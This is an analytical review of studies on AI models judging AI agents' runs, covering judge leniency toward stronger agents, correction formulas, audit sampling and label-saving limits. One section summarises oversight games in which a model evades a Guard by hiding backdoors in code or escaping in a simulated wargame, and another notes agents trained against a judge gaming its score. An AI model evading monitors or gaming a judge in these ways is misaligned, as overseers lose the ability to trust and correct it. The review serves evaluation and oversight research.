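To detect a sudden drop in judges' accuracy, a study needs many agents with closely spaced abilities, including several on each side of the drop. Low accuracy on a single agent may only reflect that agent's habits. For example, when GPT-6 Sol rejected successful conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it cited the agent's tool-calling habit in nearly a third of them. The study also needs several judges, and a score for each judge on the tasks the agents attempted.

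Finally, a study needs enough failed runs from each agent. If the false acceptance rate is near 50% and jumps by 20 points between two neighbouring agents, the study needs about 100 failed runs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the jump. An agent that succeeds 77.6% of the time must attempt about 440 tasks to produce that many failures, and one that succeeds 95% of the time must attempt about 2,000.

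### How a steady cause can look sudden

Suppose the judge forms an impression of each run's quality and accepts the run if that impression exceeds a fixed threshold. Its impressions of failed runs and of successful runs each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average for successful runs is 2 standard deviations above the threshold, so the judge accepts 98% of them. As agents improve, the judge's average impression of their failed runs rises.

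| Average failed run, relative to the threshold | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| J | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Each column is an equal step in how convincing the failures are. The first step adds 14 points to false acceptance, the next two add 34 points each, and the last adds 14. A team whose agents moved from −1 to +1 in two upgrades would see J fall from 0.82 to 0.14 and might suspect that something had broken, even though the failures in the model became more convincing at a steady rate.

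The same curve can count as gradual in one study and sudden in another, depending on the range of agents tested. The steepest fifth of the range contains about a third of the rise in false acceptance if the agents range from −2 to +2, but 68% if they range from −5 to +5.

Mixing tasks has the opposite effect. If how good failures look also varies between tasks, with a standard deviation of 2, moving the average from −1 to +1 raises false acceptance only from 33% to 67%. A benchmark can therefore show a gradual decline even though the judge's verdicts on any one kind of task change quickly.

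### Is there a break among the coding agents?

Li plots each agent's within-task contrast against its success rate for the 35 agents in the main study and the eight built on OpenHands. The paper does not fit a curve or break point to these plots, or include a table of each agent's error rates. Its other figures show that a break would be hard to find at either end of the success-rate range.

There are too few weak agents to tell whether the decline at that end is gradual or sudden. An appendix gives the success rates of 30 of the 35 agents. Of these, 29 are between 53.6% and 77.6%, and the other, o4-mini, is at about 45%. So at most six agents are below 53%, including the weakest, at 20.0%.

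That weakest agent probably also accounts for the lowest false-acceptance rates, because the three judges' minimums of 9.5%, 7.5% and 2.0% would be exactly 19, 15 and 4 of its 200 failures. If so, much of the range in false acceptance depends on one agent that is much weaker than the rest.

There are enough strong agents, but they have too few failures to show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. The two best agents have 56 failures each, so a measured false-acceptance rate of 50% would have a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%. The difference between two such agents would be uncertain by about 19 points either way, ignoring any precision gained by comparing them on the same issues. Noise could therefore easily create or hide a 15-point jump between neighbouring agents.

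The OpenHands agents have between 66 and 122 failures each. Three resolve 50% to 55% of issues and five resolve 63% to 73%. Because no agent falls between these groups, the data can't show whether the judges' leniency jumps in that gap or rises steadily across it. The published rates and failure counts also imply that all three judges were most lenient with the strongest agent, which uses GPT-5. GPT-6 Sol accepted 38 of that agent's 66 failures, or 58%, with an interval of 46% to 69%.

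The results for Agentless, a simpler system that used GPT-4o, suggest that not all agents belong on one curve. Agentless resolved only 40.4% of the issues, yet all three judges accepted a larger share of its failures than they did for the OpenHands agent whose failures they accepted least often. GPT-5 mini accepted 49.3% of Agentless's failures and 33.6% of that OpenHands agent's.

The within-task contrast can also slightly distort the shape of the curve. Weak agents fail many easy issues, where their failures are compared mostly with those of other weak agents. This understates how much less convincing their failures are than those of strong agents. Strong agents fail mainly on hard issues, where their failures are compared with those of agents at every level. A steady rise could therefore look flatter among weak agents and steeper among strong ones.

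The threshold model does help with the earlier question of whether stronger agents affect GPT-6 Sol more or less than the other judges. In the model, the gap between a judge's lowest and highest false acceptance rates across the OpenHands agents corresponds to a shift of 1.5 standard deviations for GPT-6 Sol, 1.2 for GPT-5 mini and 1.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judges may therefore be responding similarly from different starting points on the curve. These shifts are based on raw rates from the extreme agents, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

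### Fifteen models judging one another's answers

*Variation in Verification* measures the capability of generators and judges on a common scale, which the agent studies lack. The scale is a model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that reach the right answer. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models without seeing the correct answers.

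To compare generators fairly, the study measured false acceptance only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. In the threshold model, the increase from 32% to 83% is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. With 83% of wrong answers accepted, Qwen2.5-72B's J on the stronger model's answers was at most about 0.17.

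Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subjects. The trend also appeared with two other prompts, with a 235-billion-parameter judge, and with two judges that reason at length, though it seems milder for the two reasoning judges. The judges accepted correct answers at a high rate throughout, and this rate rose only slightly as the generator got stronger.

These results are stronger evidence than the coding study that better models' mistakes are harder to catch, but they don't show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. The published charts space the generators evenly in order of strength, so two neighbours could be almost equal or far apart in ability. The paper doesn't fit a curve of false acceptance against the generator's pass rate or against the gap.

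The decline could be gradual if it happens because stronger generators make fewer obvious errors. Llama 3.1 8B made such an error when asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. When GPT-4.1 mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing conclusions, these errors were rarer in answers from stronger generators.

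### Better judges on easy and hard problems

The same study does plot each judge's balanced accuracy against its pass rate. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2 and is averaged here over answers from all the generators. Over all problems the relation is close to a straight line, but it changes when the problems are grouped by the 15 models' average pass rate.

On problems of medium difficulty (average pass rate 40% to 50%), judging accuracy rises steadily with the judge's own pass rate, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems (10% to 30%), it soon levels off, in mathematics at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, or a J of 0.30. On easy problems (80% to 90%), the relationship is linear until the judge's pass rate reaches about 0.9, and then small gains in pass rate go with large gains in judging accuracy.

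The last pattern looks the most like a sudden change, but the pass-rate scale could produce it. Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so judges with quite different abilities can have similar pass rates near the top. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both have pass rates near 100%, yet their balanced accuracy differs by about 0.1. Each curve is also based on only 15 judges and shows the effect of the judge's ability averaged over generators, not the effect of the gap.

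The study's more direct comparison, between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as filters for removing wrong answers, doesn't suggest that weak judges fail suddenly. Qwen2.5-7B's disadvantage shrank as the generator got stronger, because GPT-4o also became worse at catching errors. The disadvantage should have grown if the smaller judge failed once the generator became too strong for it. On the strongest generator's answers to the ordinary-language reasoning problems, both judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o accepted more of them than Qwen2.5-7B.

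### Tasks the judge cannot solve

A judge might solve the task itself and accept only answers that match its own. Its verdicts would then become useless or misleading as soon as the task exceeded its ability.

That sudden change on single tasks need not produce a sudden change across a benchmark. Suppose the judge solves a share s of the problems. If there are many possible answers, the judge's wrong answers rarely match the agent's, so the judge accepts about s of the correct answers and almost none of the wrong ones, and J is roughly s. With three possible answers and evenly spread mistakes, the judge also accepts (1 − s)/2 of the wrong answers, so J is (3s − 1)/2. In both cases J falls linearly as s falls. J would drop suddenly only if many tasks became too hard for the judge at about the same point.

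In the three-answer case, a judge can also do worse than chance. If s is 0, the judge rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5. *Variation in Verification* found worse-than-chance judging on hard reasoning problems and gives this explanation, noting that some of these problems have only three possible answers.

There is more direct evidence that judges work this way at least some of the time. When judging an answer to a problem about drawing coloured balls from two bags, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and rejected the correct answer of 1/3. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. Across the judges, false rejections rose steadily as problems got harder, but difficulty had no consistent effect on false acceptances among judges that didn't reason at length.

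This doesn't match the coding results, where false acceptance was highest on issues that few agents solved, perhaps because a judge without its own solution tends to accept a plausible patch when unsure. Li's data could be used to test this explanation, because GPT-5 mini attempted the same issues that it judged. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-5 mini accepted more failed patches on issues that it had failed to solve.

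### Runs too long to read, and training against the judge

Length limits can also make a judge fail abruptly on a single run, since it can't assess steps it never receives. An old verifier could become unusable after an upgrade to the agent that lengthened most runs past the verifier's limit. Most of the coding runs that Shum and colleagues examined were too long for earlier verifiers. If run lengths vary widely, the share of runs the verifier can't read would grow more gradually.

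In the OpenHands comparison, length had no such effect. The judges received shortened versions of 29 of the 1,981 patches because the originals exceeded 60,000 characters, and leaving out those 29 changed neither average correlation. This is a weak test of length limits in general, because a patch is usually much shorter than the run that produced it.

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts could cause a sharper change. Li cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that training against a fixed reward model kept raising the score that model gave, while true performance eventually fell. This turning point comes from optimising against the judge and could happen whether or not the agent is more capable than the judge.

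### Oversight as a contest between models

The second controlled study measures the gap directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of models play games in which one, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from evading oversight. Each model gets an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

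- Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard wins 50% of games against an equal opponent, 36% at a 100-point disadvantage, 24% at 200 and 9% at 400. This S-shaped curve is close to the one in the threshold model and has no sudden drop. But the smoothness comes from the formula, so it isn't evidence that real oversight declines smoothly.

Engels and colleagues then relate skill in each game to general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more capability no longer helps. Under this assumption, the rate of improvement can change suddenly, but skill itself can't. In a simple counting game, the results roughly followed all three stages, and models stopped improving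 once they found the best strategy. A Guard that has levelled off would start to win less often if the Houdini kept improving.

The main experiment used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden malicious function, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step must succeed. The last column gives the success rate of this method when the gap in general capability is 400 points.

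| Game | Guard's skill as general capability rises | Houdini's skill as general capability rises | Nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The capability gap alone doesn't determine these results. In Debate, more capable debaters do no better, so the outcome depends on the judge's level and not on the size of the gap. Backdoor Code looks most like the coding study, since stronger Houdinis win more often, but they do so because more of their backdoors work. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models are no more likely to escape the Guard.

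### Do these curves apply to trajectories?

Agents in the earlier benchmarks usually try to complete their task, while a Houdini tries to beat its overseer. The games also record only who won, so they don't separate false acceptance from false rejection. In Wargames, another language model decides whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like.

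The reasoning problems are closer to ordinary judging, but each has a short final answer that the judge can try to work out. A judge of a web or customer-service run must establish what happened in an environment it usually can't operate. It may lack a decisive screenshot or have one that makes the failure obvious, and either could move the curve or change its shape. The judges in that study were also mostly small and are now old.

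Verma and colleagues' AgentJudgeBench (2026) provides a grid of results on agent tasks, but it can't locate any sudden drop in judging accuracy because it has only five generators and their order of strength is disputed. Its narrow band of scores on hard requests depends on which generators were chosen, so it is not a plateau in judging ability.

Li's coding data come closer to what the question requires, because they cover 35 agents and include one judge whose own success rate on the same issues is known. Publishing the number of failures that each judge accepted from each agent would let others look for a sudden change. Running the other judges as agents would place them on the same scale. Using all 500 issues instead of 250 would give the strongest agents about 110 failures each, just enough to detect a 20-point jump between agents of neighbouring strength.

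## Comparing an old agent with a new one through a fixed judge

Even with the same judge, comparing an old agent with a new one can give an inaccurate estimate of how much the agent has improved, because the judge may accept more of the stronger agent's failures.

In the invented example below, J is again TPR − FPR, and q is the share of runs that the judge accepts.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
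| True success rate p | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| TPR | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Share of runs accepted q | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The true gain is 10 points and the judged gain is 14. The 4-point error is the sum of two larger errors that partly cancel. If the judge had treated both agents alike, the judged gain would have been 4.5 points, 45% of the true gain. The judge's greater leniency towards the new agent adds 9.5 points. If the new agent had been no better than the old one, the same leniency would have produced a judged gain of 11 points.

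Some teams rerun the judge on a stored set of labelled runs to check that its verdicts haven't changed. Li points out that this detects only changes in the judge. The stored runs come from earlier agents, so the check can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes only on the new agent's runs.

In an extreme case, the better model gets the lower score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this happens when a judge marks two-choice questions against its own answers and the models are right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge knows 84 of 100 answers. A model that gets those 84 and six others right will match the judge on 94 questions, because the two also share ten wrong answers. A better model that gets those 84 and 11 others right will match the judge on only 89. Judges of agents seldom compare answers so directly, but the example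 shows how a judge can penalise an agent for answering correctly when the judge is wrong.

High agreement with the labels doesn't rule out a wrong ranking either. A judge that agrees with the labels on 90% of each agent's runs is guaranteed to rank two agents correctly only if their true success rates differ by more than 20 points, because its errors could raise one agent's measured rate by 10 points and lower the other's by 10.

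### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li measured these errors on 20 pairs of old and new versions among the 35 coding agents, and chose the pairs before collecting the main verdicts. Twelve pairs replace a model with its successor, such as GPT-5 with GPT-5.1. The other eight differ in reasoning effort, surrounding software or model variant. The software tests show a clear improvement in nine pairs, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The tests are inconclusive for the other eleven.

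Three judges assessed every pair, giving 60 comparisons. The judged change differed from the tested change by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 at most. Errors of this size matter because in half of the pairs, the two versions differ by less than five points on the tests. The judges overstated the new version's gain by 2.8 points on average. As in the invented example, this combines two opposing errors. The judges treated the two versions differently, which added about 6.8 points, and they understated real differences, which removed about 4.

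In eight of the 60 comparisons, someone relying only on the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the new agent was better, though the tests can't establish that. For example, all three judges put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4 by 10 to 16 points, while the tests put it ahead by 4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran with newer agent software and higher reasoning effort, its success rate fell by 0.4 points on the tests but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol.

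Those two Sonnet comparisons are the only ones of the eight in which the new version did no better on the tests. The other six upgrades may be real improvements, so the judges were overconfident about them but not necessarily wrong. In three further comparisons, the judge missed an improvement that the tests confirm.

The judges' decisions therefore disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 comparisons, or 18%. Li also simulated judges whose errors depended on the task but not on the agent, and these disagreed with the tests more often, in about 33% of comparisons. A judge with the same error rates for both agents makes real improvements look smaller, so many become undetectable. Extra leniency towards a stronger agent partly offsets this, but it can also make an uncertain improvement look established.

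This may also help explain why the judges rank all 35 agents fairly well. Kendall's rank correlation between the judged and tested orders is 0.71 to 0.79, so the judges put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs in the right order. Many of those pairs are far apart in ability, but successive versions of an agent are often close, so a good overall ranking is weak evidence that the judge can assess the next upgrade.

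Close comparisons are hard even without a judge. Huang compared the ten highest-scoring submissions on SWE-bench Verified using their official test results on all 500 issues. With a minimum difference of two points, 39 of the 45 pairs had no clear winner. After Huang allowed for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

### Reusing the old agent's error rates

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the earlier formula for the success rate that a judge reports, q = FPR + J × p:

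- p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction of this kind for language-model judges. Their confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the judged runs and the labelled runs used to estimate the judge's error rates. They describe the method as unbiased even when the two sets differ in distribution, but Li notes that it assumes constant error rates. It can therefore handle a change in how often the agent succeeds, but not a judge that becomes more lenient.

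In the invented example, correcting with the new agent's own error rates gives (0.81 − 0.60) / 0.30 = 0.70, which is the true rate. But a team has those error rates only if it has labelled some of the new agent's runs. If it reuses the old agent's error rates, it gets (0.81 − 0.40) / 0.45 = 0.91. The team knows from its labels that the old agent's true rate is 0.60, so it would report a gain of 31 points. The true gain is 10 points, so the uncorrected estimate of 14 is much closer.

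The correction fails because it divides the whole judged gain of 14 points by the old J of 0.45, when only 4.5 of those points come from the real gain. Dividing 4.5 by 0.45 correctly recovers the real gain of 10 points. The other 9.5 points come from the judge's leniency, and dividing them by 0.45 produces an error of 21 points.

A smaller J makes this worse. With an old J of 0.2, an extra 9.5 points of leniency would become an error of 47.5 points, and a one-point chance error in q would become five points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, identifies this 1/J effect as a general risk when researchers apply one set of error rates to several models.

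Li tested the correction on all three kinds of task. The table shows the average error in the difference between two agents, in percentage points. The uncorrected τ-bench figures are approximate because they come from the published ratios.

| Tasks | Uncorrected verdicts | Corrected with the other agent's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Web (AgentRewardBench) | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 3.8 | 19.5 |
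| Customer service, airline (τ-bench) | about 7 | 28 |
| Customer service, retail (τ-bench) | about 11 | 46 |

On coding tasks, the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' median J on the version pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the formula magnified their errors about three to five times. In 35% of the comparisons, it gave a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with the nearest possible value. The correction did less harm on web tasks, where the judges had a much higher J.

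Sampling noise explains only part of the increase in error on coding tasks. The correction multiplied the average error by 1.5 to 1.7 for simulated judges that treated all agents alike, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also depends on the judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, the correction raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it assessed before its outage.

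### Close pairs of customer-service agents

*GAUGE*, published in September 2026, shows the same difference between broad and close comparisons on τ²-bench. The researchers tested 14 models from six providers on airline and retail tasks, most at two randomness settings, which gave 25 agents. Claude Opus 4.8 read the full conversations, including the tool calls, and scored each from 1 to 7. Ranking the agents by average score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the benchmark's own measure of success (correlation 0.94).

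When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse agent higher in two of 211 pairs. When they differed by less than 10 points, it made this mistake in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. When they differed by less than five points, it was wrong 45% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The main explanation can't be that the judges are weaker than the agents. When run as agents, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 82% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 84%, close to the 87% of the best agent in the study. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 77%, but as a judge it misordered 30% of the close pairs, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5.

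Some of these mistakes may come from noise in the agents' measured success rates rather than the judge. Each rate has a standard error of three to six points, so a difference of less than 10 points could easily be chance, and the agent that scored lower could be the better one. The paper argues that this noise doesn't explain the 31%, but its main check resamples the models and mostly shows how uncertain that figure is, with an interval from 12% to 50%.

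The researchers also tried to recalibrate the judge by using people's ratings to adjust its scores for each of the simulated customers' six personalities, such as impatient or sceptical. This raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting. On a personality left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68, lower than with no adjustment. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the recalibration failed because a bias measured on one group didn't carry over to another, though here the new group was customers instead of agents.

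### Combining judges and declining to rank

Averaging the scores of four judges didn't help order the close pairs in *GAUGE*. The average misordered 27 of the 87, as many as Claude Opus 4.8 alone and one more than GPT-5.4 alone. The paper attributes this to the judges' scores being highly correlated and to the judges misordering the same pairs. That can be only part of the reason, because the paper also compares five ways of scoring the agents, and of the 60 pairs that at least one of them misordered, only four were misordered by all five.

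On the coding tasks, a majority vote of Li's three judges had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges. Averaging the probabilities that the judges gave with their verdicts reduced the error to 3.0 points, but a bias between versions remained. Combining judges works best when their biases oppose each other, as they did in the reversed τ-bench ranking, but a team needs labels for the new agent to know whether the biases are opposed.

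Errors in *GAUGE* did fall when the judge declined to rank two agents whose scores were close enough for the gap to be noise. Among the close pairs that the judge still ranked, it put the worse agent first in 14.8%, about half the original rate. But it ranked only 31% to 49% of the close pairs, depending on the threshold. At the strictest threshold, these rates would mean four mistakes in 27 ranked pairs, with 60 pairs left undecided. The improvement is uncertain with so few pairs, and the method gives no answer for most of the comparisons where a team would want one.

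### Labelling a sample of both agents' runs

The most reliable remedy is to label some of the new agent's runs. Li recommends choosing tasks at random and labelling both agents' results on each, so an audit of 80 tasks needs 160 labels. Using the same tasks for both agents prevents a difference in task difficulty from distorting the comparison.

Li simulated such audits for the 20 pairs of coding agents. With 80 tasks and no judge, the 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide on average and contained the tested difference 94.3% of the time. Intervals based only on a judge's verdicts contained it in 80% of comparisons. The audit's intervals are reliable but too wide to confirm a five-point improvement, since they extend about 7.5 points either side of the estimate.

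Prediction-powered inference combines the labels with the judge's verdicts on all the tasks. It starts from the judged gain and uses the labelled tasks to measure how far the judge is off:

- estimated gain = judged gain on all tasks + average of (true gain − judged gain) on the labelled tasks

In the invented example, the judged gain is 14 points. If the judge overstates the gain by 4 points on the labelled tasks, the corrected estimate is 10 points. Unlike the reused correction, this method measures the judge's errors on both agents' own runs and doesn't divide by J. A judge that treats the agents differently therefore doesn't bias the result.

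Poor verdicts can still add noise. On the coding pairs, the basic method widened the interval at 80 tasks from 14.9 to 19.8 points. A tuned version called PPI++, which gives the verdicts less weight when they predict the labels badly, narrowed it from 14.9 to 14.2 points, or by about 5%. On web tasks, where the judges were more accurate, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

The judge helps so little partly because successive versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ show which version is better, and the judge has to get both verdicts right on such a task to detect the difference. Across the coding tasks, the correlation between the judged difference and the true one was only 0.21.

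Li's planning example shows how many labels a close comparison needs. Suppose two versions of an agent differ by five points overall and have different outcomes on 25% of tasks. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a 300-task benchmark must label both versions on about 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with a judge as informative as the typical web judge. To establish that the new version is better on future tasks of the same kind, the team needs about 778 tasks without the judge or 613 with it, and both numbers exceed the benchmark's 300 tasks.

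In very small audits, the tuned method has too few labels to set its weight well. With 20 coding tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true difference only 89.5% of the time. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

The labels must also measure the outcome the team cares about. In *GAUGE*, three people rated how satisfying 150 conversations were. In 23 (57.5%) of the 40 conversations they rated satisfying, the agent had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. An audit based on those ratings would not show which agent completes more tasks.

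### When a judge can't save more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels a judge can save. Let A be the share of a model's outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the label, and let p be the model's true success rate. The limit applies when:

- 0.5 ≤ A ≤ p

Under this condition, the squared correlation between verdicts and labels is at most 0.5. No unbiased method that combines them can then make the labels worth more than twice their number, however many extra verdicts the judge provides. A team that would need 200 labels without the judge still needs at least 100 with it. (The lower bound of 0.5 excludes judges that are usually wrong, since reversing the verdicts of such a judge could make them informative.)

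The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts and methods that use only the verdicts and labels, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the task. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give scores.

The result applies when A ≤ p, meaning that the judge's accuracy at judging is no higher than the model's success rate at the task. Equivalently, the judge is no more accurate than a program that accepts every run. People often summarise the result as a limit on judges weaker than the model they evaluate, which is accurate for two-choice questions, where A is the judge's own accuracy at answering them. Because the condition generally concerns accuracy at judging, Dorner and colleagues make an exception for cases where judging is much easier than doing the task.

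For agents, the condition can fail for a weak judge and hold for a strong one. GPT-4o agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's web runs, and 61.3% of those runs succeeded, so the limit doesn't apply even though GPT-4o is the older model. A judge with GPT-6 Sol's median error rates would be right about 74% of the time on a coding agent that resolves 77.6% of issues, so the limit would apply, although GPT-6 Sol is probably the stronger coder.

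Even where the limit doesn't apply, the savings in labels can be modest. With GPT-4o's error rates on Operator's runs, each label would be worth about 1.6 labels without the judge. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that each label was worth more than two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The theorem also concerns the success rate of a single model, and judges usually save fewer labels when comparing two versions. On the coding tasks, Li found that an ideal use of one judge's verdicts would make each label as useful as 1.13 labels without the judge for estimating one version's success rate, but only 1.08 for estimating the difference between two.
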